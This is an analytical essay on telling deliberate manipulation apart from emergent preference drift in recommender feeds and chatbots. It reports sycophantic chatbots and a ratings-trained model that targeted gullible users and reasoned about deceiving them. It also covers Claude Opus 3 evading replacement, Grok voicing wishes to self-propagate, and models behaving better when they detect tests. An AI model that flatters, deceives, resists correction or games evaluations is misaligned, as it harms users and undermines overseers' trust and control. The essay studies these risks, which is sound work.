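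When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations, it answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built on each confirmation. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this makes it look more reliable than it is. The scale has only four levels, and rating a mild case as moderate would still count as agreement. The exact rates may be wrong, but the difference between the rates for relationships and software is probably too large to be a mistake.

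Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings can therefore help a developer find harm that users notice, but training a chatbot on them also rewards it for harm that goes unnoticed.

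People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who confides in Claude about a breakup may simply like Claude more than someone whose code won't run. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by assigning replies at random, and their results support the same conclusion.

Sharma and colleagues also found that these problems became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Neither study followed people over months of use. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that repeated conversations could gradually make people more confident while narrowing the questions they ask. This would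 be emergent preference drift if it also changed what they wanted, but the argument is a conjecture without new data.

### What developers do with ratings now

Human feedback is still central to training chatbots, according to Sharma and colleagues, but developers often combine it with examples that AI models generate from a written set of principles. In RLHF, a user's thumbs-up affects the chatbot only through a preference model, which scores the chatbot's answers.

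Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would favour harmful answers as users seemed to. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into harmful behaviour, such as making someone's moral decisions for them, and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. If the model had favoured harmful answers, more of them would have been selected as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. The preference model was therefore better than raw user approval, but it did little to discourage harmful answers.

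After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if people come to regret being flattered. But it also gives a model more time to raise its score by changing its users, as the long-horizon recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

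Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a listing on the benchmark site Wizwand, shows that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons with earlier models don't show how often the new ones flatter people. A 75% fall could mean a drop from 40% of answers to 10%, or from 4% to 1%.

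### Targeting that nobody planned

Williams and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for thumbs-ups from users, and it learned to treat gullible users differently because that earned more reward. It behaved much like a human counsellor who gives 98 clients sound advice and encourages the two most dependent ones to take drugs. Most people would conclude that the counsellor had picked his victims, but nobody had instructed the model to look for vulnerable people. It didn't need lasting aims of its own, only a habit of answering some people differently. The researchers included gullible users because they expected trouble, but a company that collected ratings from the public could include some without knowing it.

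A company could produce similar conversations on purpose. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some got a version with a hidden instruction to steer them, for instance towards depending on the chatbot or spending money. If a chatbot tells a lonely person to confide only in it, an outsider reading the conversation can't tell whether a hidden instruction or training on ratings caused it.

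The conversation may not show how much influence the chatbot had. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion, and the methods' scores didn't track how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

Williams and colleagues trained a model with users of whom 10% were gullible, then had it write private notes before replying. The notes almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving users for the users' benefit. Taken literally, this fits the functional definition of intent, since the model seems to be planning how to affect someone. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at an answer. The training hadn't used such notes, so they may have been rationalisations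 of behaviour the model had already learned. Even if the model was planning to deceive people, that wouldn't show that its developers wanted it to.

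## AI systems that might shape public opinion for their own ends

In the cases so far, either a person or company wanted to change people's views or nobody did. But an AI system could also manipulate people for its own ends. It might acquire aims that its makers didn't choose and shift public opinion to achieve them. Researchers call a system with such aims misaligned. Nobody has shown an AI system doing this to a real public, but parts of the argument that one could are well supported.

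### The argument in steps

1. An AI system acquires lasting aims that its makers did not choose.
2. It would achieve more of them if the public trusted it, depended on it and did not want to correct it.
3. It talks with a very large number of people.
4. It can tilt its answers in ways that change minds without people noticing.
5. Small tilts in a consistent direction add up to a change in public opinion.

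The third step is already true. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion.

Experiments support the fourth. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The researchers introduced the bias themselves, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of a biased AI, but not about how an AI might become biased.

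A slight bias in a widely used AI assistant could change the result of a close vote. As a partly speculative example, suppose 50.5% of voters support a law to regulate AI, 60% of those supporters use the same assistant, and its bias turns 2% of those users against the law. Support falls by 50.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.6 points, to 49.9%, and the law loses a referendum. The copies of the assistant wouldn't need to coordinate, because they all run the same model. But nobody knows whether small effects add up like this in everyday life, where people forget things and hear other views.

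The idea that an AI system might shape public opinion for its own ends assumes that it has aims extending beyond the current conversation, which is mostly conjecture. Without such aims, it would gain nothing from next year's public opinion. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude Opus 3 gave evasive answers when it faced replacement, protecting its goal from correction, but researchers had told it to defend that goal at all costs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that when testers asked Grok what it would do without duties or constraints, it expressed desires to modify itself, become more intelligent and propagate itself. This is weak evidence of real aims, because the question invites a fantasy and Grok's training data presumably includes a lot of science fiction.

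### Would the assistant intend it?

Suppose that when someone asks about an AI company's safety failures, an assistant mentions them briefly and dwells on the company's promises, and readers come away trusting AI companies a little more. The functional definition of intent requires only that an observer can understand the assistant as planning for this effect, while two formal tests of intent are more exact.

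Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a causal test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility (EU), meaning its average score over the possible results. With two options, a soft answer and a candid one, the assistant intends to affect trust if

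EU(soft) ≤ EU(candid, with trust fixed at the level the soft answer would produce)

The outcomes held fixed must also be the smallest set that makes this true, which keeps irrelevant side effects out.

Suppose an assistant plans its answers to earn the most points. It gets 10 points if trust in AI companies rises and 1 point if its answer is accurate. A softened, inaccurate answer that raises trust scores 10, and a candid one that doesn't raise trust scores 1, so the assistant softens its answer. If trust rose to the same level whatever the assistant wrote, the softened answer would still score 10, but the candid one would score 11. The assistant would then choose the candid answer, so it was softening its answers to raise trust.

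An assistant trained on ratings might get 0.8 points of approval for a soft answer, which also raises users' trust in AI companies, and 0.6 for a candid one. To test whether the assistant intends to raise trust, we can hold trust at the level the soft answer produces, whichever answer the assistant gives. If users approve of soft answers because they are more pleasant to read, the soft answer still gets more approval, so the assistant intends the approval and the extra trust is a side effect. But if users approve because they have come to trust AI companies, the candid answer also gets 0.8, so by this test the assistant did intend to raise trust as a means to approval.

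If a slant in an assistant's answers came from its training data, the assistant may just be reproducing the tone of the press releases it learned from. It would then write the same answer whether or not the answer changed anyone's trust, so any change in trust is unintended.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out in full the criminal-law test that the first section applied to the click ranker. For direct intent, an agent must have had other options, foreseen the result and aimed at it. Ashton also accepts an "implicit aim", which exists whenever the agent could foresee that some other action was less likely to cause the result. An assistant that foresaw the rise in trust and could have been candid would therefore intend the rise, even if it sought only approval.

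This seems too broad. A patient who has a rotten tooth pulled could have avoided the pain by staying at home, so the patient would directly intend the pain. Yet Ashton uses this case as an example of a different category, oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent considers almost certain. Ashton also gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't need the passengers to die, but knows they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. This is oblique intent to kill even if the bomb is unreliable, because the test is how likely the deaths are if the plan succeeds.

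An assistant trained on user ratings may soften its answers to please people. Even if a single softened answer changes nobody's mind, giving such answers to ten million people will almost certainly change some people's views. An assistant that foresaw this would obliquely intend it, meaning that it expected the effect with near certainty without aiming for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intent does not cover oblique intent, so *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a way to add it.

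| Source of the tilt | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ashton |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No intent to raise trust | No intent, unless the assistant foresees the effect |
| Ratings | Intent only if the approval depends on the added trust | Oblique intent if the assistant foresees the effect as almost certain; direct intent if implicit aim counts |
| Planning | Intent | Direct intent |

The assistant's answers could be identical in all three rows, so an investigator would have to know what the assistant predicts and values to tell them apart. Ashton is hopeful about this because a court can inspect an algorithm but not a defendant's mind. Carroll and colleagues are less hopeful because a language model's picture of the world is implicit and hard to extract.

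The result of the causal test also depends on how the investigator describes the situation. If the investigator treats "users approve" and "users trust AI companies" as a single variable, the ratings-trained assistant counts as intending to produce that trust, but if they are separate variables, it may not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which description is right.

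### What developers test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would add severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory and lists it under misuse by people. It has a separate threshold for misalignment, which a model reaches if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will undermine human control. Neither threshold specifically addresses a model that sways the public for its own ends, but a test of how well a model can change people's beliefs is relevant whether a person or the model chose the aim.

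Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It stayed below Google's early-warning alert threshold. The model also solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its situation and 1 of 4 on stealth. Google has since released more capable models.

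The manipulation result comes from the most thorough experiments any developer has described in these documents. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants learned about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, either by talking with Gemini 3 Pro or by reading cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone.

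In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the version without those instructions. Both versions changed people's policy views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to predict how much a model will change people's minds. The 8.8% is a little worrying because nobody had asked for those tactics, but the researchers had still chosen the goal, and they didn't test whether Gemini would pursue one of its own.

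xAI relied on a much simpler test, a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword, without using the word itself and before the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, against 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. That is a lot to conclude from a word game against a small model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading models, found that the most manipulative model on one task is often not the most manipulative on another. It also offers some reassurance, since the most extreme behaviour required prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation, and the researchers expect no substantial near-term harm from what they observed.

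Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This weakens all such evaluations because a model may behave better when its input looks like a test.

### Favouring themselves, their makers or AI

A model that tilted its answers to suit itself might favour AI-written text, including its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models then in use scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and academic papers, some described by people and some by AI. The models picked the AI-described items more often than human judges did.

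Neither result requires the model to have an aim, since it may simply rate familiar phrasing more highly. The effect could still put people who write without AI at a disadvantage if companies let models screen job applications or choose suppliers.

There is also some evidence that models favour their developers. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for several manipulative habits, including a bias towards the developer's own products, and concluded that developers had explicitly designed some models this way. The chatbots' answers alone can't show that the bias was deliberate, because a model could also learn it from its developer's marketing. xAI tested whether Grok would act on its own initiative against people with highly unethical plans. Grok 4.20 acted against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios but against xAI in only 4%. This looks like loyalty to its developer,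 though the two sets of scenarios may have differed in other ways.

None of these studies tested for the softened criticism in the invented case. Researchers could test for it by asking a model about the same safety failure at an AI company and at a chemical company, then comparing its answers.

### Cultural drift without a schemer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how culture could come to work against human interests even if no AI system is scheming. Until now, people have created the songs, stories and arguments that make up a culture and decided which to pass on. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with those people, which limited how far a culture could drift from what people need.

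AI systems could weaken that limit by doing more of the writing, recommending and summarising, and eventually much of the reading. Ideas would then spread partly because they suit AI systems and the companies competing to sell them. For example, assistants that are pleasant about AI might keep more customers, their text might end up in the training data of later models, and warmth towards AI might become the normal tone. This could happen without any assistant intending it, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, so it would be emergent preference drift across a whole society.

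This account doesn't rely on AI systems having lasting aims, which is the most doubtful step in the argument about misaligned systems, and it would still apply if every model did what its maker wanted. But it is hard to test, because culture has always changed and people disagree about which changes are against their interests. It also assumes that people won't notice and push back, although they have often rejected technologies and fashions they came to dislike. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pushing back gets harder as the economy and the state depend less on people.

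### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that persuasion is hard. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than manipulation by people. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and people have more reason to resist changing their minds when something is at stake. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Even in experiments, AI is often no more persuasive than people. In one experiment with 25,982 participants, AI-written text moved views on policy by 9 points and human-written text by 8.

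The point about distribution applies much less to assistants than to propaganda, because users open the assistant themselves and ask it what to think. Some effects also last. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. However, talking people out of a false belief may be easier than talking them into one, and researchers don't yet know whether AI is equally good at both.

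Another objection is that rival models' effects on opinion will cancel out, but this depends on whether they push in different directions. Suppose five equally popular assistants each move their own users' opinions by two points, in random directions. The typical net shift across all users is about 0.9 points (2/√5). If all five push the same way, the shift is the full two points. Competition therefore helps with questions where models differ, such as which party to vote for. It helps less with attitudes to AI itself, because companies train their models on similar text and all benefit if the public trusts AI.

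The sceptics' best objection is that nobody has shown that AI systems have coherent, lasting aims of their own. A model that flatters one user and lectures the next may have no aim beyond the conversation. The usual reply is that training already produces behaviour developers didn't want, as with the model that learned from user ratings to target gullible people. Lasting aims are also more useful to systems that plan over longer periods. These are good reasons to keep testing for such aims, but they don't show that any current model has them. For now, a consistent bias in an assistant's answers is more likely to come from its training data, its ratings or its owner than from the assistant's own plan.

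## What evidence separates intent from optimization

Anyone who accuses a company of manipulating people has to answer the first section's questions about change, cause, foresight and intent with evidence. The question of cause splits in two, which makes five separate claims:

1. People changed.
2. The system caused the change.
3. A particular objective or edit made the system behave as it did.
4. Someone foresaw the effect.
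5. Someone wanted it.

Emergent preference drift requires the first three and the absence of the fifth.

### What each kind of proof can show

A before-and-after survey bears only on the first claim. A randomized experiment can establish the first two, because the only systematic difference between the groups is the system they used, but it doesn't show why the system behaves as it does. The seven-week experiment on X's feed would have given the same result whether the feed's tilt came from ranking posts by predicted likes or from an order to produce it.

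Audits with test accounts record what a system shows under controlled conditions. No real person reads those feeds, so an audit can't show that anyone's preferences changed. It also gives only indirect evidence about what caused any tilt in the feeds.

Code and weights are relevant to the third claim. In 2023, X's published code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Predicted engagement doesn't explain these multipliers, so somebody must have added them. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, the 2025 release no longer applies them. It instead passes the checkmark to the ranking model as an input, and X didn't release the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the checkmark still helps.

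Published code can also be misleading. The same audit found 36 settings in leftover 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A careless reader could accuse X of something it had stopped doing. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

A change log can tie a behaviour to an edit and a date, as with Grok's answers about South Africa, but it doesn't by itself show intent to manipulate, since engineers sometimes add a boost to correct a bug. Internal research is relevant to the fourth claim, though only for the people who read it. Messages and testimony are usually the only direct evidence of the fifth, and witnesses may hold a grudge or want to protect their jobs.

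X's code may also provide evidence about what its staff knew. It can label each post as left, right or neutral and log how many of each kind it served to each viewer. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The logging is off by default, but if X turned it on, staff had figures on the political balance of people's feeds and would struggle to argue that they couldn't have known about a tilt.

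The "someone" in the last two claims might also be the AI system. Carroll and colleagues describe a test for this, based on work by Kenton and others. Researchers change the effects of the system's actions and check whether the system adapts. For example, they could retrain a simulated recommender in a world where hostile posts no longer make readers click more later. If the recommender stops showing those posts, it had been showing them for their effect on readers.

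### What the cases established

| Case | People changed | System caused it | Objective or edit found | Someone foresaw it | Someone wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contagion experiment | In what they wrote | Yes | Yes | As a possibility | Unclear |
| Cambridge Analytica | Not measured | Not measured | Partly | Claimed to | Yes |
| Simulated recommenders | Simulated users only | In simulation | Yes | Researchers did | No |
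| X's feed, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's 2018 ranking change | Parties said so | Parties said so | Yes | Yes, by 2019 | No sign |
| TikTok | Not measured | Not measured | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Boost for Musk's posts | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Unknown | Wanted reach |
| Grok's prompt edits | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flattering chatbots | In experiments | In experiments | Partly | As a risk | No sign |

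(AI systems with aims of their own are missing because nobody has found a case.)

No case has good evidence for all five claims. Journalists and courts get company messages that academics seldom see, but unlike academics, they don't run experiments. Facebook's contagion experiment comes closest because the company altered the feed, measured the result and published it.

### What would a pure engagement ranker have shown?

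An investigator trying to separate a deliberate edit from a by-product of optimization needs to compare the real feed with the feed that a ranker optimizing only for engagement would have shown the same people from the same available posts. Suppose a reader's chronological feed has 14 conservative posts in 100, the real feed has 20, and an engagement-only feed would have had 19. Optimizing for engagement accounts for five of the six conservative posts the algorithm added. The sixth could come from a deliberate edit, a spam filter or a bug.

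The company could build this benchmark most easily, by ranking the posts again on its model's own predictions, without any filters or special multipliers.

Outsiders can try to rebuild a platform's ranking algorithm. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) reconstructed X's 2023 algorithm from its published code and calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election. They did this to compare scoring rules, but the same method could supply a benchmark for detecting edits to an algorithm. Because the readers are simulated, the benchmark would be only as good as the model of how people respond.

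To serve as a benchmark, a rebuilt ranker also has to use the weights in force at the time. In 2023, X's formula gave a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose a post that starts an argument has a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 5% chance of a like, while a holiday photo has chances of 0.5%, 4% and 30%. Counting only these three actions, the argument scores 0.305 and the photo 0.258. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut a reply to 5 points. If the other two weights stayed the same, the argument would now score 0.135 and the photo 0.215. Both formulas rank purely for engagement, but they put different posts first because somebody chose different weights.

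An easier method is to adjust for the engagement that posts received. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) set up two accounts that followed 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. They saved the accounts' feeds every half hour for four weeks. Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the posts by all 64 politicians but made up 37.9% of the group's appearances in the "For you" feed. For the Social Democrats, the figures were 12.5% and 1%.

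AfD posts also got more likes and retweets, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how often each post should have appeared given its engagement. AfD posts still appeared 1.09 times more than expected. But the left-wing BSW had the largest unexplained advantage, at 3.97 appearances per post. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to help the AfD, which Musk had endorsed.

The regression explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, or 6% without party affiliation. It left out what the posts said and what the reader was likely to enjoy, so those factors may explain the party differences. It could also hide a deliberate boost. If X had boosted AfD posts, more people would have seen and liked them, and the extra likes would have counted as popularity in the regression.

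Some audits remove the test account's own behaviour from the comparison. The accounts in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) never clicked on anything, which isolated the effect of whom they followed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* notes that even then, the algorithm may be reflecting preferences it learned from other users.

This objection also applies to a finding that might look like evidence of an edit. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for different types of user, so personal taste doesn't explain the tilt. An owner's instruction could produce this pattern, but so could a model that had learned that right-leaning posts get more engagement on average.

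Researchers can check audit methods on a platform where they know nobody has interfered. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, simulated a Twitter-like service that maximizes engagement and tested how audit results depend on how many accounts a test account follows and how long its sessions last. If an audit method pointed to interference on such a platform, that would be a false alarm.

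### Signs of an edit

Without a full benchmark, investigators have to rely on less direct signs:

- The change is sudden. An edit takes effect at once, whereas tastes usually drift. But audiences can change quickly too. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with contentious accounts rose after Musk bought the company, and attributed this to an influx of sympathetic users.
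- The change costs engagement. A ranker that wants clicks has no reason to keep showing posts that people scroll past. But companies also give up clicks to remove spam or to keep users for longer, and X's code includes an option to add random noise to its weights.
- The change affects one topic. This is what a political order would look like, but it could also follow a news event or a badly designed filter. X's Grok model can label posts "spam" or "low quality", and the released code doesn't define either term. If the model mislabels posts about one subject more often, they will disappear more often.
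- The owner benefits. In a two-party system, though, any tilt helps one side, so an owner with a preference has an even chance of benefiting from an accidental one.

One innocent event can produce several of these signs together, as Musk's endorsement of Trump may have done in July 2024. A loss of engagement is probably the most informative of the four signs, because an endorsement doesn't explain why a ranker would keep promoting posts that people ignore.

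### Two calculations

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. All the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 0.2 probability that someone is steering a feed and a 0.8 probability that it ranks only for engagement. An audit then finds a political tilt. The investigator gives such a tilt a probability of 0.9 under steering and 0.5 under engagement ranking, since engagement often favours one side. The new probability of steering is

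(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 0.2 probability that someone is deliberately steering an AI system, then finds that its outputs favour one side. This tilt is almost certain if someone is steering, but it is also common if nobody is, so it raises the probability only to 0.31. The investigator then finds a log of a manual boost for the favoured side. If such a log is fifty times likelier under steering, the probability rises to about 0.96. If engineers often added such boosts to fix bugs, the log might be only five times likelier, and the probability would be 0.69.

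Ten more audits would not replace the log as evidence, because once one audit has found a real tilt, both explanations predict that the others will find it too. Counting each one as new evidence as strong as the first would wrongly push the probability above 0.99.

The second calculation concerns TikTok in January 2026, when political posts nearly vanished for a day and recipe posts vanished with them. Suppose someone thought that political suppression and an outage were equally likely. An equal fall in recipe posts has a probability of 0.05 under suppression and 0.9 under an outage, so the probability of suppression falls to

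(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.025 / 0.475 = 0.05

Even someone who had been 90% sure of suppression should lower their confidence to about 33%. The calculation covers mass suppression but not the hiding of a few posts.

### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle these questions. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders monitor a live recommender, because the results might damage their reputation.

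Researchers have also lost some access to social media data. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to reverse this. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Researchers can ask these services directly for public data. For internal data, they must first persuade a national regulator that they are independent, can keep the data secure and need it to study a risk to society. The law neither mentions nor excludes source code in this context. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the duty to share data now extends to a chatbot.

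The route to internal data has produced little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports, from a conference talk, that they still hadn't approved any in mid-September. One team applied for TikTok data the day the process opened in October 2025 and waited almost four months for an answer. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

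Bruns adds that researchers had asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. These results would be especially valuable because they can show how a ranking change affected users and what the company knew when it adopted the change.

Public data is easier to get, but X resisted even that. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. The three work for the groups that took X to court. In February 2026, a Berlin appeals court ended the case by ordering X to give one of the groups data on the Hungarian election. The court held that researchers have a right to public data and can enforce that right themselves.

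X also received a €120 million fine in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to speed up applications, charge nothing and lift its ban on eligible researchers collecting public data automatically. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient.

Access to a platform's research tools doesn't guarantee useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, recorded the posts that test accounts saw on Instagram and TikTok around two elections, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. On Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of them. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information about a post that the website sends to a user's browser. It left out moderation labels and signs that TikTok had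 reduced a post's reach, which a researcher looking for a deliberate edit would need.

Regulators can demand more than academics can, but companies contest their demands too. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all three companies are challenging requests from Ofcom, the British regulator, and that X called them the most burdensome it had received from any regulator.

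Evidence of what executives foresaw and wanted has come mostly from whistleblowers and lawsuits, because even researchers with access to a platform's data are unlikely to get its chief executive's emails. Both sources are selective, since whistleblowers take what they think matters and plaintiffs quote what helps them. They are also unpredictable. For example, Meta's settlement in August 2026 ended a trial that might have made more of its records public.

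### Choosing an objective for its side effects

An owner who wants angrier voters could compare several respectable objectives, notice that one of them promotes hostile posts, and adopt it instead of adding a secret multiplier. The feed would match the engagement-only benchmark exactly, the code would contain no edit, and the owner could truthfully say that the ranker only maximizes comments. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes the related argument that preferences once visible in X's code are now inside a trained model.

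Code and audits can't separate intent from optimization, but a company's choice of objective can leave evidence of intent. Suppose a company tests two objectives. One raises clicks by 2% without changing the political content readers see, while the other raises clicks by 1.5% and shows readers 30% more hostile posts. If the company adopts the second, increasing clicks can't be the reason it chose that objective over the first.

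Refusing a harmless fix would also be evidence about a company's intent. Li and Gao propose holding back a post's full boost until the model predicts enough replies and quotes, which take more thought than a like. In their simulation, this moved attention away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement. If a company got the same result in a live test and still refused the fix, protecting engagement would not explain the refusal. The company might instead fear seeming biased against the sources that lost readers.

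A series of choices can be stronger evidence of intent than a single choice. If a company picks between pairs of equally engaging objectives eight times, and each pick is as likely to help one party as the other, the chance that all eight help the owner's party is 1 in 256. Investigators can also look at what the owner does when an objective's political side effect reverses. An owner who cares only about comments will keep the objective after it starts to favour the other party.

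All of this depends on records of what the company tested and rejected. In January 2026 the European Commission extended until the end of the year an order requiring X to preserve material about its algorithms, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. An owner could avoid creating such records by choosing an objective on a hunch about its political effects. But checking the hunch would require measuring those effects, which would create a record.

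## Which remedies fit which cause

Most remedies act on either deliberate steering or drift, so a remedy chosen for the wrong cause may change nothing. In the first section's invented example, one feed uses a weight of 1.5 that its owner secretly set, and the other uses an ordinary model trained on clicks. Both show readers the same 20 hostile posts. The table shows how five remedies affect each feed.

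| Remedy | Owner-set feed | Click-trained feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for secretly favouring a party | Gives the owner a reason to stop | No effect, because nobody favoured a party |
| Public log of ranking changes | Reveals the 1.5 | Shows a routine retraining |
| Forced sale | Removes the owner who wanted the tilt | New owners inherit the same ranker |
| Ranking by what readers say they want more of | The owner can add a weight to the new score | Stops rewarding hostile posts, if readers don't ask for them |
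| Test of readers' attitudes before launch | Tells the owner that the plan works | Reveals the three-point shift |

The *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, similarly concludes that no single measure covers all the risks of personalization and that each measure has drawbacks.

### Deterring an owner

Penalties and disclosure work best together. Suppose secretly favouring a party would bring an owner benefits worth 1% of the company's turnover, and the fine for it is 6% of turnover. If the chance of getting caught is one in 20, the expected fine is only 0.3% of turnover, so the owner still profits. If a compulsory change log raises that chance to one in four, the expected fine rises to 1.5%, which is more than the benefit.

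Published prompts and logs show only the changes they record, so they would not show a slant that came from training. Limits on who may edit a system, such as a rule that two engineers must approve every change, would stop a rogue employee but not an owner who can dismiss both engineers.

### Changing what the system learns

Fines for deliberate manipulation can't deter preference drift, because nobody chooses to cause it. To address drift, engineers have to change what the system optimizes, or at least measure its influence on users' preferences before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues did both with a recommender that was penalized for shifting preferences, but they tested it only on simulated users.

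Google has measured something similar in real people. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments on whether search adverts change the people who see them. Google showed two random groups different adverts for a period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what people had learned from the earlier adverts. People who saw low-quality adverts learned to ignore adverts, and Google used the results to halve the number it showed on mobile searches.

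A platform could test a new ranker this way by showing two groups different feeds for three months, then showing both the same feed and surveying them. Google had a commercial reason to run such a test, since it earns less from people who ignore adverts. A company whose ranker makes readers angrier and more active has no such reason, so drift also calls for outside audits.

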